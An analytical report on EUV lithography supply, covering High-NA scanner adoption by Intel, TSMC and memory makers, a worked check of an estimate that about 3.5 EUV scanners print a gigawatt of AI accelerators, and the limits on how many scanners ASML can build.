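Intel's 14A process will be a better test. *TSMC embraces high-NA EUV* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that Intel plans to start volume production with High-NA in 2028. But Intel is also offering a low-NA version of 14A and has said that the process would work without High-NA. This protects Intel's customers if the new scanners underperform, and suggests that 14A does not depend on High-NA's resolution.

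Intel also has reasons to adopt High-NA early besides the cost per layer. Raaijmakers recalls that Intel once relied on multi-patterning with immersion scanners instead of adopting EUV, and fell so far behind that it had to have its most advanced chips made in Taiwan. Intel now wants to win manufacturing customers from TSMC, and experience with High-NA is one of the few things it can offer that TSMC cannot.

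### Why memory makers can move sooner

Memory makers plan to use High-NA in production about two years before TSMC. ASML and Samsung jointly announced that it would be introduced in DRAM in 2028 at the latest (ASML, 2026). Reuters reports that SK Hynix has also announced plans for 2028, and that Micron has ordered scanners without setting a date.

Memory makers can adopt High-NA sooner than logic makers because several of their small dies fit inside the halved exposure field. The scanner can run at its full 175 wafers an hour without stitching two exposures together. In the cost comparison, a High-NA exposure then costs 2.6 times as much as a low-NA one, compared with 3.4 times for a stitched processor. DRAM also repeats the same tightly packed cell billions of times, so engineers can concentrate on making a few patterns work, while logic chips contain a much wider variety of shapes.

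High-NA scanners are useful to a memory maker even before it uses them for production. SK Hynix planned to use its first EXE:5200B to build prototypes quickly, including some for memory that it would later manufacture on low-NA and DUV scanners, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML and SK hynix assemble industry-first 'commercial' High-NA EUV system*. With a single exposure, engineers don't have to develop a multi-patterning process each time they want to test a new layout.

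ASML had previously estimated that DRAM makers would switch in the 2030s, so the 2028 dates are earlier than it expected. But they are still plans, and memory makers have reason to be careful. Patel and colleagues blame Samsung's loss of its lead in DRAM partly on adopting low-NA EUV too quickly. They wrote that, as of late 2023, Micron had the densest DRAM in the world and made it with DUV.

| Company | Planned use | Start |
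|---|---|---|
| Intel | Selected layers of some 18A processors | In production by July 2026 |
| Intel | 14A logic, with a low-NA alternative | 2028 |
| SK Hynix | DRAM | 2028 |
| Samsung | DRAM | By 2028 |
| Samsung | Presumably logic | 2030 |
| TSMC | Advanced logic, process not named | 2030 |
| Micron | DRAM | Scanners ordered, no date |

### How ready the scanners are

ASML had ten High-NA scanners running at four customers in September 2026 and was shipping or installing three more, according to *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* (van Gerven, 2026). Fourteen months earlier it had completed six, so it has been adding six or seven a year. In 2023, ASML planned to ship 20 a year by 2028, a target Patel and colleagues called impossible. To meet it, ASML would have to roughly triple its recent rate.

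Use of the scanners has grown faster than their number. Intel had exposed 30,000 wafers on its first two by early 2025. The total for all High-NA scanners reached 500,000 in December 2025, according to Malik, and passed 1.35 million by mid-July 2026. In September, Intel reported exposing more than a million wafers itself, including those for tests and research as well as products.

These totals are still small by factory standards. The count rose from 500,000 to 1.35 million in about seven months, or roughly 4,000 exposures a day across all the scanners. A single EXE:5200B running nonstop at its rated speed would make 4,200. Ten scanners would average about 400 a day each, compared with roughly 945 for the average EUV scanner in 2022. Research use explains much of the gap, since engineers developing a process spend time changing settings and measuring results.

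Availability is the main weakness ASML still has to fix. The scanners were ready for production 80% of the time in February 2026 and 84% by July. ASML is aiming for 90% in the fourth quarter and 93% in the longer term. Reaching 90% would give each scanner 7% more working time than in July and bring High-NA to about the level at which low-NA scanners entered volume production. The light source has been less of a problem. Patel and Koch report that it delivered 110% of its target power, while one early low-NA production model began at half its target.

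Published throughput figures range from 110 to 185 wafers an hour, but not all are for the same conditions. ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE* page rates the EXE:5000 at a dose of 50 mJ/cm², and Malik gives its speed as 110 wafers an hour. Braun, in *With ASML's New EXE Generation, High-NA EUVL is Ready for Practical Use*, cites an older figure of 185 for the same model under ideal conditions. The two figures would be consistent if the older one was for 20 mJ/cm², a dose ASML used in earlier ratings. The difference in time per wafer would then imply 10.6 seconds of overhead per wafer, close to the 10.2 seconds calculated for the low-NA NXE:3400C.

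At the same dose, the EXE:5200B's rated throughput is about 60% higher than the EXE:5000's. The 1,000 W light source seems unlikely to be the reason for this speed, though Malik says it is. ASML shipped the first EXE:5200B in 2025 but still described the 1,000 W source as a proof of concept in February 2026.

ASML gave no dose for the 135 wafers an hour that the EXE:5200B reached in acceptance tests. If the test used 50 mJ/cm² and no stitching, the scanner ran 23% below its specification of 175. However, van Gerven reports that it met its productivity specification, so the test more likely used conditions that slow the scanner. Either stitching at 50 mJ/cm² or an unstitched test at about 70–80 mJ/cm², assuming 7 to 10 seconds of overhead, would explain the figure. Until ASML publishes the conditions, 135 wafers an hour is the demonstrated speed. At that speed, the cost ratio is 3.4 for chips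 of any size.

### What High-NA adds before 2030

When low-NA scanners are scarce, a High-NA scanner can be worth buying even if it is not the cheapest option. Reuters reports that ASML has sold almost all of its low-NA scanners through 2027. In *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*, Shilov (2026) says demand will probably exceed supply in 2028 as well. A chipmaker that cannot get another low-NA scanner will care less about the cost per exposure than about how much work a High-NA scanner can take over.

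If both run at the same fraction of their rated throughput, a High-NA scanner exposes about three wafers in the time a low-NA scanner exposes four. Where one High-NA exposure replaces two low-NA exposures, a High-NA scanner does the work of about 1.5 low-NA scanners, and where it replaces three, about 2.3. But on a layer that low-NA can print in one exposure, it does the work of only about three-quarters of a low-NA scanner. High-NA therefore adds the most capacity for processes that would otherwise need a lot of EUV multi-patterning.

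Few AI processors made before 2030 will use High-NA. TSMC, which Raaijmakers estimates makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, will not use it in production until 2030. Intel's 14A process could produce AI processors from 2028, but only if their designers move orders to Intel. High-NA is more likely to reach AI hardware through memory, because accelerators need large amounts of HBM. If Samsung and SK Hynix keep to their schedules, some of the DRAM in HBM could be made with High-NA in 2028 or 2029. Memory makers might then need fewer low-NA scanners, leaving more for TSMC.

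The small number of High-NA scanners also limits their effect. Thirteen EXE:5200Bs running at 45% of their rated speed would make about 9 million exposures a year. This is optimistic because several of the existing High-NA scanners are slower research models. All EUV scanners together made 52 million exposures in 2022, and chipmakers have installed many more scanners since then. Even if every High-NA exposure replaced three low-NA ones, the gain would equal about half of the 2022 total, and most layers in production today do not need three low-NA exposures.

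imec's *Preparing High NA EUV for high-volume manufacturing* predicted volume production in 2025–2026, but by 2026 only Intel had reached it, on a few layers that can also be made with low-NA scanners. Memory makers, however, have moved sooner than ASML had estimated. If adoption sped up further, memory would benefit first, while TSMC would still need a process designed around High-NA before using it for AI processors. Through 2029, the supply of those processors will depend on low-NA scanners.

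## How much EUV capacity does a gigawatt of AI chips take?

Operators describe data centres by the electricity they draw, so forecasters often measure the supply of AI chips in gigawatts. A gigawatt of chips is enough to fill data centres that together draw one gigawatt. In the March 2026 interview, Patel estimated that about 3.5 EUV scanners running for a year can print a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators, along with the memory and other chips those accelerators need. He gave the main numbers but skipped some steps, which other sources can fill in.

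### The estimate, line by line

Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin systems needs about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM. Each 3 nm wafer makes 20 passes through an EUV scanner, so the 3 nm wafers need 1.1 million passes. He says the 5 nm and DRAM wafers bring the total to about 2 million, but doesn't say how many passes each type needs.

That leaves about 900,000 passes for the 5 nm and DRAM wafers. TSMC's 5 nm process uses EUV for up to 14 layers, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML and TSMC Reveal More Details About 3nm Process Technology*, so the 6,000 wafers at 5 nm would take 84,000 passes. The remaining 816,000 passes, spread over 170,000 DRAM wafers, come to 4.8 per wafer, which the table rounds to five.

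| Wafer type | Wafers per gigawatt | EUV passes per wafer | EUV passes per gigawatt | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm logic | 55,000 | 20 | 1,100,000 | 54% |
| 5 nm logic | 6,000 | 14 | 84,000 | 4% |
| DRAM | 170,000 | 5 | 850,000 | 42% |
| Total | 231,000 | | 2,034,000 | 100% |

A DRAM wafer needs a quarter as many EUV passes as a 3 nm wafer, but a gigawatt of AI chips takes three times as many DRAM wafers as 3 nm wafers. Memory therefore accounts for more than two-fifths of the EUV passes.

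Patel assumes that a scanner exposes 75 wafers an hour and is running 90% of the time. In a year of 8,760 hours, it makes

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 = 591,300 passes

and 2,034,000 / 591,300 = 3.4 scanners. Patel rounds this to 3.5.

The same 3.5 scanners can print another gigawatt of chips each year, so over ten years they could supply ten gigawatts if the number of passes per gigawatt stayed the same. Patel therefore counts the 250 to 300 scanners already in factories, as well as new ones, when he derives a ceiling of about 200 gigawatts a year for 2030.

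### EUV passes on a logic wafer

TSMC's 3 nm processes differ in how much EUV they use. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023) estimates 25 EUV layers for the first version, N3B. AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution* gives the same number as a maximum, citing China Renaissance and SemiAnalysis.

The later N3E process needs fewer EUV exposures than N3B. TSMC said it had replaced double patterning with a single EUV exposure on three critical layers. WikiChip Fuse takes this to mean three layers of lines and three layers of the vertical connections between them, which would cut the total from 25 exposures to 19. WikiChip Fuse expected most customers to choose N3E over N3B, so Rubin presumably uses a process descended from N3E.

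ASML's figures also support Patel's 20 passes. In *Business model and capital allocation strategy*, Dassen (2024) told investors that advanced logic would need an average of 19–21 EUV exposures in 2025. ASML is well placed to know how chipmakers use its scanners, although it counts everything from 7 nm down as advanced logic.

Dassen expected an average of 25–30 EUV exposures per wafer in 2030. He counted each High-NA exposure as two low-NA ones and expected four to six High-NA exposures per wafer, so the actual number of exposures would be 21–24. TSMC will only be starting to use High-NA that year, so most of its wafers may still need 25–30 low-NA exposures.

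Moving from 3 nm to 2 nm seems to add few EUV layers. Live in the Future's *ASML Just Announced 30% More EUV Capacity* (2026) gives 20–22 layers for TSMC's 2 nm process, and WikiChip Fuse had expected the layer count to rise much less than it did with N3B. Neither estimate comes from TSMC. If the number of wafers stayed the same, 22 passes per wafer instead of 20 would add 110,000 passes per gigawatt, or about 5%.

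### EUV passes on a DRAM wafer

Patel's total implies five passes, which matches Dassen's average for DRAM in 2025. It also fits SK Hynix's reported use of EUV. TweakTown's *SK hynix ramps 1c DRAM to 6 EUV layers*, citing ZDNet Korea, reports that the company used EUV on four layers of its 1b generation of DRAM and planned five or more for the next generation, 1c.

The generation before those, 1a, had one EUV layer according to the same report, but TechInsights' *SK Hynix D1a EUV 16 Gb DDR5 DRAM Transistor Characteristics*, a laboratory study of a finished chip, found EUV at two levels. Layer counts in press reports may therefore be off by about one.

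Five passes may be slightly too many for Rubin. SMM's *SK Hynix Triples EUV Investment for 1c DRAM* (2026) reports that SK Hynix is developing 1c DRAM for HBM4E, the successor to Rubin's HBM4. This suggests that SK Hynix's HBM4 uses an older DRAM generation with four EUV layers. Micron's share could need even fewer passes, since Micron was making its densest DRAM entirely with DUV in late 2023. At four passes per wafer, memory would take 680,000 passes, and the whole gigawatt would take 3.2 scanners.

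Later accelerators will need more EUV for their memory. SMM says Nvidia plans to launch Rubin Ultra, which uses HBM4E, in the second half of 2027. Dassen expected DRAM to average 7–10 EUV exposures per wafer by 2030, counted the same way as for logic. At ten, 170,000 DRAM wafers would take 1.7 million passes, more than the 3 nm wafers in Patel's estimate take now. The trend could reverse if memory makers learn to stack DRAM cells vertically within a die, because each EUV pass would then produce many more bits. Patel expects this "3D DRAM" around the end of the decade or early in the next.

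### How many accelerators make a gigawatt

Patel does not say how many accelerators his gigawatt contains, which makes the wafer counts harder to check, but we can estimate the number roughly from prices. TrendForce reports an analysts' estimate of about $7.8 million for a Vera Rubin rack, a cabinet of 72 accelerators with their processors, memory and switches. Patel puts the cost of a whole gigawatt at roughly $50 billion. Assuming 65% of that is spent on racks, it would cover about 4,170 of them, or 300,000 accelerators.

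Each accelerator would then account for 3.3 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and of the other chips in the rack. If the figure were 2.5 kilowatts instead, a gigawatt would hold 400,000 accelerators and need a third more wafers of every kind. Chips that draw more power for their size need fewer wafers per gigawatt, whether or not they do more computing. A gigawatt measures electricity, so the same number of scanners can supply more computing power if chip designs improve.

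### Checking the 3 nm wafers

Each Rubin accelerator contains two compute dies of nearly the maximum size and eight stacks of HBM4, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Rubin GPUs enter production*. A gigawatt therefore needs about 600,000 good compute dies. Live in the Future gives 65 dies per wafer for the 814 mm² die of Nvidia's H100, which is close to the maximum number of complete dies that fit on a wafer.

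Some of those dies will be faulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research organisation estimates chipmakers' use of wafers and memory, puts typical yields at advanced nodes at 50–85%, with large dies at the lower end. TSMC has also said that N3E has about as few defects as its 5 nm process had at the same age, AnandTech's *TSMC* reports, so there is no reason to assume unusually bad yields at 3 nm. At 60%, a wafer gives 39 good dies. If packaging ruins another 5%, 37 remain, and the accelerators need

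600,000 / 37 ≈ 16,000 wafers

With Epoch AI's range of yields, a gigawatt of AI chips takes about 11,000 to 19,000 wafers. Patel's figure of 55,000 is roughly three times the top of that range. Even if the entire $50 billion were spent on racks and only half the dies worked, the accelerators would need just 30,000 wafers.

Other chips must make up much of the difference. Patel says Nvidia's CPUs, switches and networking chips are mostly moving to 3 nm along with Rubin. SemiAnalysis lists the Vera CPU and its separate memory among the parts of a compute tray, the drawer that holds the accelerators. But to reach 55,000 wafers, these supporting chips would have to account for about 39,000, more than twice as many as the accelerators. That seems high, so Patel may also be assuming poorer yields or more accelerators per gigawatt.

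Other figures from Patel's firm support the idea that the firm counts whole systems. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* cites the firm's calculation that a quarter of the 3 nm wafers now used for smartphones could make about 700,000 more Rubin accelerators. If each wafer provided 18 or 19 accelerators, as the 37 good dies imply, this would take about 38,000 wafers, so smartphones would use only about 150,000 a year.

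That would be less than a tenth of TSMC's 3 nm output, which Epoch AI estimates at about 400,000 wafers in the last quarter of 2025. Phones almost certainly use more, because Epoch AI thinks Apple probably consumed more 3 nm wafers in 2025 than the four leading designers of AI accelerators combined. If 300,000 accelerators and their supporting chips together take 55,000 wafers, the 700,000 Rubins need 128,000 wafers and phones use about 510,000 a year, which is far more plausible.

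Total output gives a similar result. According to The Decoder, AI accounts for just under 60% of 3 nm production in 2026. At the production rate of late 2025, AI's share is about 950,000 wafers a year, enough for 17 gigawatts at 55,000 wafers per gigawatt. Patel expects American data centres to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026. At 16,000 wafers per gigawatt, the same wafers would supply 59 gigawatts, far more than he expects anyone to install.

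Neither check is fully independent, because SemiAnalysis produced both the share of wafers and the estimate being tested. The timing is also inexact, because data centres are still installing many accelerators made on 5 nm-class processes, and chips reach customers weeks or months after TSMC finishes the wafers. The figure of 55,000 wafers seems reasonable for complete systems but is probably high. At 30,000 wafers, the total would be 1.5 million passes, or 2.6 scanners.

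### Checking the DRAM wafers

The memory figure is more plausible. If each of an accelerator's eight HBM4 stacks contains twelve 3-gigabyte DRAM dies, the accelerator has 288 gigabytes of memory, and 300,000 accelerators need 28.8 million dies. Patel says a stack is roughly 11 to 13 mm wide, and Epoch AI uses a footprint of 11 × 11 mm, so about 420 to 500 dies fit on a wafer. Assuming 300 of them survive manufacturing and stacking, the HBM takes 96,000 wafers.

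The rack also contains ordinary DRAM for its CPUs. TweakTown reports 75 terabytes of fast memory per rack. The HBM would make up 21 terabytes of that, leaving 54 terabytes of ordinary DRAM, or about 225,000 terabytes across 4,170 racks. The 16-gigabit die that TechInsights examined measures 52.6 mm², so a wafer holds about 1,200 dies, or 2.4 terabytes. The ordinary DRAM therefore needs about 94,000 wafers.

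Together, the two kinds of memory take 190,000 wafers, 12% more than Patel's 170,000. Newer DRAM fits more bits into the same area than the chip TechInsights examined, which would narrow the gap. The close match is partly luck, because the number of racks and the HBM yield are both assumptions. But the calculation shows that 170,000 is about right if it covers all the memory in the rack, and too high if it covers only HBM.

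Korean securities firms estimate that Micron's HBM lines produce about 55,000 wafers a month (Tsai, 2026). At that rate, those lines would need nearly two months to make the HBM for one gigawatt.

HBM needs so many wafers because it stores fewer bits on each one. In the calculation above, an HBM wafer holds 0.9 terabytes, against 2.4 for ordinary DRAM. The Decoder reports that the ratio is similar, at about three to one, and could approach four to one.

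Replacing HBM with ordinary DRAM would save a lot of EUV capacity, but the accelerator would spend much of its time waiting for data. Patel calculates that an HBM4 stack, with 2,048 connections each carrying about 10 billion bits a second, supplies roughly 2.5 terabytes a second. Ordinary DRAM along the same length of chip edge would supply only 64 to 128 gigabytes a second.

### Checking the scanner's speed

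Patel's figures of 75 wafers an hour and 90% uptime give an average of 67.5 wafers an hour over the year. That is far below ASML's ratings, as is normal in a working factory. ASML's old planning rule implies about 540,000 passes a year per scanner, so a gigawatt would need 3.8 scanners. EUV scanners averaged about 345,000 passes each in 2022, and at that rate a gigawatt would need 5.9 scanners.

In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* on the SemiWiki forum, user nl objected that ASML's ratings are two to three times Patel's figure and asked whether higher doses or multi-patterning could explain the difference. Higher doses explain part of it, but multi-patterning does not, because a second exposure counts as another pass.

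The objection is partly right for new machines. Patel said he was ignoring throughput improvements for simplicity. If an NXE:3800E averages 40–50% of its rated 230 wafers an hour, as the planning rule implies, it makes roughly 800,000 to 1 million passes a year, and a gigawatt needs only 2 to 2.5 such machines. Patel's figure of 3.5 better describes the mix of old and new scanners now in factories.

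Chen (2026), in *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026*, argues for a much lower speed based on a recent order. Garg (2026), in *SK Hynix invests in EUV as AI boom tightens conventional DRAM supply*, reports that SK Hynix plans to buy about $8 billion of EUV equipment from ASML by the end of 2027. Chen estimates that this will buy about 40 scanners and assumes that half of them will serve a planned expansion of 100,000 DRAM wafers a month. With five EUV layers per wafer, the expansion needs 500,000 passes a month, so each of the 20 scanners must make 25,000 a month, or 833 a day. If that is the most a scanner can make, a gigawatt of AI chips takes 6.7 scanners.

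The order is weak evidence for such a low speed, because nobody outside the companies knows how many scanners it covers or what each will be used for. Van Gerven (2025), in *SK Hynix to double EUV capacity with 20 new units*, reported a plan for only about 20 machines by 2027. If half of them were for the same expansion, each would need to make 600,000 passes a year, almost exactly Patel's figure. A memory maker may also buy more scanners than it needs at first, to leave room for research and later generations with more EUV layers.

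### How far the answer can move

The first row of the table uses Patel's inputs, with the two missing pass counts filled in. The other rows change one input at a time, except for the last row.

| Case | Passes per gigawatt | Passes per scanner per year | Scanners per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's inputs | 2.03 million | 591,000 | 3.4 |
| 150 wafers an hour | 2.03 million | 1,183,000 | 1.7 |
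| ASML's old planning rule | 2.03 million | 540,000 | 3.8 |
| Chen's reading of the SK Hynix order | 2.03 million | 304,000 | 6.7 |
| 30,000 wafers at 3 nm | 1.53 million | 591,000 | 2.6 |
| 25 passes per 3 nm wafer | 2.31 million | 591,000 | 3.9 |
| Four passes per DRAM wafer | 1.86 million | 591,000 | 3.2 |
| 2.5 kW per accelerator instead of 3.3 | 2.71 million | 591,000 | 4.6 |
| ASML's 2030 exposure counts | 3.04 million | 591,000 | 5.1 |
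| ASML's 2030 counts at 150 wafers an hour | 3.04 million | 1,183,000 | 2.6 |

Scanner speed matters most because it affects every EUV pass. Doubling it to 150 wafers an hour halves the number of scanners needed, to about 1.7, while changing the layer count of one type of wafer usually changes that number by less than 15%. The number of accelerators per gigawatt also affects both logic and memory, and is one of the least certain inputs.

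The 2030 rows use the midpoints of Dassen's ranges, 27.5 exposures for 3 nm-class logic and 8.5 for DRAM. They hold the number of wafers constant, although accelerators' dies, memory and power draw will have changed by then. The rows mainly show that the need for scanners can fall only if throughput rises faster than the number of exposures. ASML's counts raise the passes per gigawatt by 50%, so scanners would have to work 50% faster in practice just to keep the number needed at 3.4.

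Some of the errors also offset one another. Patel's 3 nm wafer count is probably too high, but the scanner speed he assumes suits today's mixed fleet, and the number of EUV layers in memory is rising. Most reasonable combinations of assumptions give about two to five scanners per gigawatt, and 3.5 is a fair central estimate for the machines now in use.

### $1.2 billion of scanners and $50 billion of data centre

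Patel compares the $50 billion cost of a gigawatt with about $1.2 billion for the 3.5 scanners that print its chips, a ratio of about 40. That is $343 million per scanner, within his range of $300–400 million. But low-NA scanners do nearly all of this work, and they cost about $200 million each. At that price, 3.5 scanners would cost $700 million, and the ratio would be about 70.

The price per scanner can't be determined from SK Hynix's $8 billion order. It would average $200 million if the order covers 40 scanners and $400 million if it covers 20, and the total may include High-NA machines.

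The comparison also sets equipment that lasts for years against a single year's output. Spread over seven years, $1.2 billion of scanners costs about $170 million a year, or 0.3% of the cost of the gigawatt they print each year. Even the finished wafers are a small part of that cost. At Epoch AI's median price of $20,000 each, which includes TSMC's profit and the cost of its other equipment, the 55,000 wafers at 3 nm cost $1.1 billion.

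AI companies could therefore pay far more for EUV capacity with little effect on the cost of a data centre. If scanner prices doubled and chipmakers passed on the whole increase, a gigawatt would cost about 0.3% more. But each missing scanner would reduce the data centre capacity that could be built each year by about 0.29 gigawatts, worth $14 billion. When capacity is short, AI companies can outbid phone and PC makers for wafers, and a higher price would do little to reduce their demand.

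But the same calculation works for any cheap part that an accelerator needs, so the gap does not mean that a scanner by itself creates $14 billion of value. Adding a gigawatt of chip production also takes more than $1.2 billion. Patel puts EUV at about 28% of the cost of a 3 nm wafer and less than 20% for DRAM, and the other tools need a factory that takes about two years to build.

A low price is also weak evidence about which part will run out first. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four leading designers of AI accelerators used about 90% of the world's HBM by value and 87% of TSMC's capacity for its main advanced packaging method, but only about 10% of its advanced logic wafers. HBM was by far their largest component cost, at $31.5 billion, compared with $7 billion for logic, and it was also one of the scarcest components that year. The logic wafers, which depend most on EUV, were easier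 to get.

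## How many EUV scanners can ASML build, and what limits the number?

ASML expects to ship about 65 low-NA EUV scanners in 2026. At 3.5 scanners per gigawatt, they could print chips for 18 or 19 gigawatts of AI data centres a year if chipmakers used them for nothing else. ASML plans to make about 85 in 2027 and is looking into making 110 in 2028, but it says this will not be enough. No other company can make up the difference, because only ASML has turned EUV from a laboratory technique into a product.

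### How ASML became the only maker

In the mid-1980s Hiroo Kinoshita, of the Japanese telephone company NTT, used mirrors to print patterns with light close to X-rays in wavelength. By the end of the decade, researchers at Bell Labs and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States were working on the same idea. The US government paid for much of the American research but cut its support in 1996. Intel then organised a consortium of chipmakers, EUV LLC, which from 1997 put about $250 million into work at the Livermore, Berkeley and Sandia national laboratories. The laboratories finished a prototype scanner in 2001.

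The consortium needed scanner makers to turn the research into a product. Nikon and Canon of Japan were the established leaders, but American officials did not want to give them the results of publicly funded research. The officials accepted ASML, which joined in 1999 and in 2001 bought Silicon Valley Group, an American scanner maker that also had access. Nikon and Canon built experimental EUV tools during the 2000s, but neither sold a production EUV machine. Both were losing customers to ASML's immersion scanners, and developing EUV would have cost them billions with no certainty that it would work.

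ASML shared the cost with its customers. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung together bought 23% of the company for about €3.9 billion. They promised another €1.4 billion for research on EUV and on larger wafers, which the industry later abandoned.

The light source caused the longest delay. Around 2012, sources produced about 10 W, while a scanner exposing 100 wafers an hour needs about 200 W. ASML bought Cymer, its Californian light-source supplier, in 2013 and demonstrated 250 W in 2017. Samsung and TSMC brought EUV into volume production in 2018 and 2019, more than a decade later than the industry had once expected.

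### From 48 scanners a year to 110

ASML sold 48 EUV scanners in 2025 for €11.6 billion, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. It has raised its production plans repeatedly since then. In April, ASML (2026) expected to make at least 60 low-NA scanners in 2026 and, if demand held up, at least 80 in 2027. In July, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at around 65 scanners, planned to add 30% for 2027 and was investigating "another 30%" for 2028.

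That wording leaves the 2028 figure unclear. If both increases were 30% of the 2026 figure, ASML would reach 65 × 1.6 = 104 scanners. If the second were 30% of the 2027 figure, it would reach 65 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 110. In the July results call, transcribed in Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), Dassen spoke of investigating a scenario of 110 low-NA scanners, so the second increase applies to the 2027 figure.

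| Year | EUV scanners | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 48, including High-NA | Sales |
| 2026 | About 65 low-NA | Expected shipments |
| 2027 | About 85 low-NA | Planned, with orders nearly complete in July |
| 2028 | About 110 low-NA | Under investigation in July |
| 2028 | Perhaps 122 low-NA | Further increase under study in October |

The last row comes from Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026), which reports that ASML is now considering adding perhaps a dozen machines to the 110.

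The 2026 figure is consistent with ASML's sales forecast. Adding the four or five High-NA scanners ASML expects to sell gives a total of about 70, or 45% more than in 2025, and the company expects its EUV revenue to grow by slightly more than 45%. To reach the later figures, ASML would need to average about 21 low-NA scanners a quarter in 2027 and 27 or 28 in 2028. It sold 17 EUV scanners in the third quarter of 2026, according to *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years* (Jacob, 2026).

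Patel's forecast of a little over 100 machines a year by the end of the decade now looks low, since the July plan would exceed that in 2028. But ASML did not yet have orders for all 110 and said it was investigating the second increase, so the 2028 figure is less certain than the 2027 one.

### ASML's warning of a shortage

In April Fouquet told shareholders that ASML would avoid becoming the industry's bottleneck "by all possible means". In the July call he said planned capacity would meet demand, though customers were still revising their forecasts. But in October he said that planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 "will not fully meet the demand of our customers", as quoted in Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). Some customers were already asking to place orders for 2029 and 2030. ASML does not appear to have changed its capacity plans since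 then.

ASML has not said how large the shortfall will be. The extra dozen scanners are how many more it thinks it might be able to make, and customers could want many more than that. TSMC, ASML's largest customer, said in July that it did not expect equipment supply to limit its expansion, according to Khaleej Times, but that was before ASML's warning. In October TSMC kept its 2026 investment plan at $60–64 billion, though spending in 2026 is weak evidence of how many scanners it will want in 2028.

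During the last shortage, at the peak of the Covid-era chip boom, ASML could meet only about half of demand (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*). For the coming shortage to be as bad in 2028, customers would have to want about 220 low-NA scanners that year.

ASML responded to the Covid shortage by preparing extra capacity that it could activate when needed. In November 2022 it aimed to be able to make 90 low-NA scanners a year by 2025 or 2026. Demand then weakened, especially from memory makers, and ASML sold 48 EUV scanners in 2025, fewer than the 54 it had shipped in 2022. The 85 planned for 2027 are within the old target, and 110 would exceed it by 22%. The 2027 plan is fairly credible because ASML and its suppliers have been preparing for that level of output for years.

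### More wafers from each scanner

The wafer capacity of the scanners ASML ships is growing faster than their number. Dassen said in July that the scanners shipped in 2027 will provide about 45% more wafer capacity than those shipped in 2026, with only 30% more machines. The average scanner shipped in 2027 would therefore have to be 1.45 / 1.30 = 1.12 times as fast as the average one shipped in 2026.

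This seems realistic given ASML's throughput ratings. In 2026 ASML is shipping both the older NXE:3600D (160 wafers an hour) and the NXE:3800E (230). In 2027 nearly all the low-NA scanners it ships will be 3800Es, with a few NXE:3800Fs (260). The table assumes that 3600Ds make up 30% of shipments in 2026, that 3800Fs make up 10% in 2027 and half in 2028, and that the rest are 3800Es.

| Year | Low-NA scanners | Average rating (wafers per hour) | Rated capacity added (wafers per hour) | Increase over previous year |
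|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 209 | 13,600 | |
| 2027 | 85 | 233 | 19,800 | 46% |
| 2028 | 110 | 245 | 27,000 | 36% |

With these assumptions, ASML would add twice as much rated capacity in 2028 as in 2026, with 69% more machines. But most of the gain in 2027 comes from ending production of the 3600D, which ASML can do only once. Later gains depend on how quickly it can make the 3800F.

The 45% compares one year's new scanners with the previous year's, so it doesn't measure growth in chipmakers' total EUV capacity. Based on Patel's count of 250–300 scanners in March 2026, factories may have about 325 low-NA machines by the end of that year. If those machines are rated at an average of 165 wafers an hour, together they can expose about 53,600 wafers an hour, and the 2027 shipments would add 37% to that capacity.

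Chipmakers can also speed up the scanners they already have. In its results video for 2025, ASML called upgrades the easiest and fastest way for customers to increase output. Many are mainly software, so the scanner does not have to stop for long, according to ASML (2026). ASML is developing upgrades for every version of its low-NA and immersion scanners, and customers have asked it to release new ones sooner. It plans to introduce more in 2027 and 2028.

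The latest 3800E upgrade adds 10 wafers an hour to each machine, so upgrading 23 machines adds as much rated capacity as one new scanner. If upgrades made the whole installed base 5% faster, the gain would be about 2,700 wafers an hour, equal to 12 new 3800Es. This would add about as much capacity as the extra dozen scanners ASML hopes to make in 2028, without taking up more space in chip factories.

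Upgrades are especially useful for the current generation of AI chips. Fouquet said in July that chipmakers are putting new scanners into 2 nm production and will later use them for 1.4 nm, while many of the upgrades will go to older processes. Some of those older lines make Nvidia's Rubin accelerators, so faster scanners there can directly increase accelerator output. The output of finished chips will rise less where wafers are waiting for another machine.

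### Clean rooms, assembly and testing

ASML plans to reach 110 scanners a year without new clean rooms. It assembles scanners in clean-room bays called cabins, some of which hold prototypes and research machines. Dassen told analysts that ASML is moving those machines elsewhere so that it can use every cabin to build scanners for customers. The company is also trying to shorten the cycle time, which Jacob defines as the time from starting production in the clean room to shipping the machine.

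If every cabin is in constant use, output is

scanners per year = number of cabins × 365 / cycle time in days

Going from 65 to 110 scanners a year is a 69% increase. With the same number of cabins, ASML would have to cut the cycle time by 41%. If moving research machines freed 25% more cabins, a 26% cut would be enough. ASML has not published the number of cabins, so the 25% is only an illustration, but it shows why the company is working on cabins and cycle time at once.

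Testing takes up part of the cycle time. ASML normally assembles and tests a complete scanner in its factory, then takes it apart for shipping and reassembles it at the customer's site. During the Covid-era shortage, ASML shipped many machines before completing the factory tests and did the final tests at the customer's site. That freed space in its clean rooms, but some faults would then have been found only in a chip factory, where they take longer to fix. The customer still had to wait for a working machine, so shipping early saved less time than one would infer from the shipment figures.

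More shipments also require more trained people to build and install the scanners. ASML says it is expanding these teams. Each scanner also needs regular maintenance for years, so the service staff has to grow with the total number of machines in use. If 325 scanners are in factories at the end of 2026, the 2027 and 2028 plans would raise the total to about 520 by the end of 2028, an increase of 60%. ASML has no EUV competitors to hire experienced engineers from, so it has to train most of them itself.

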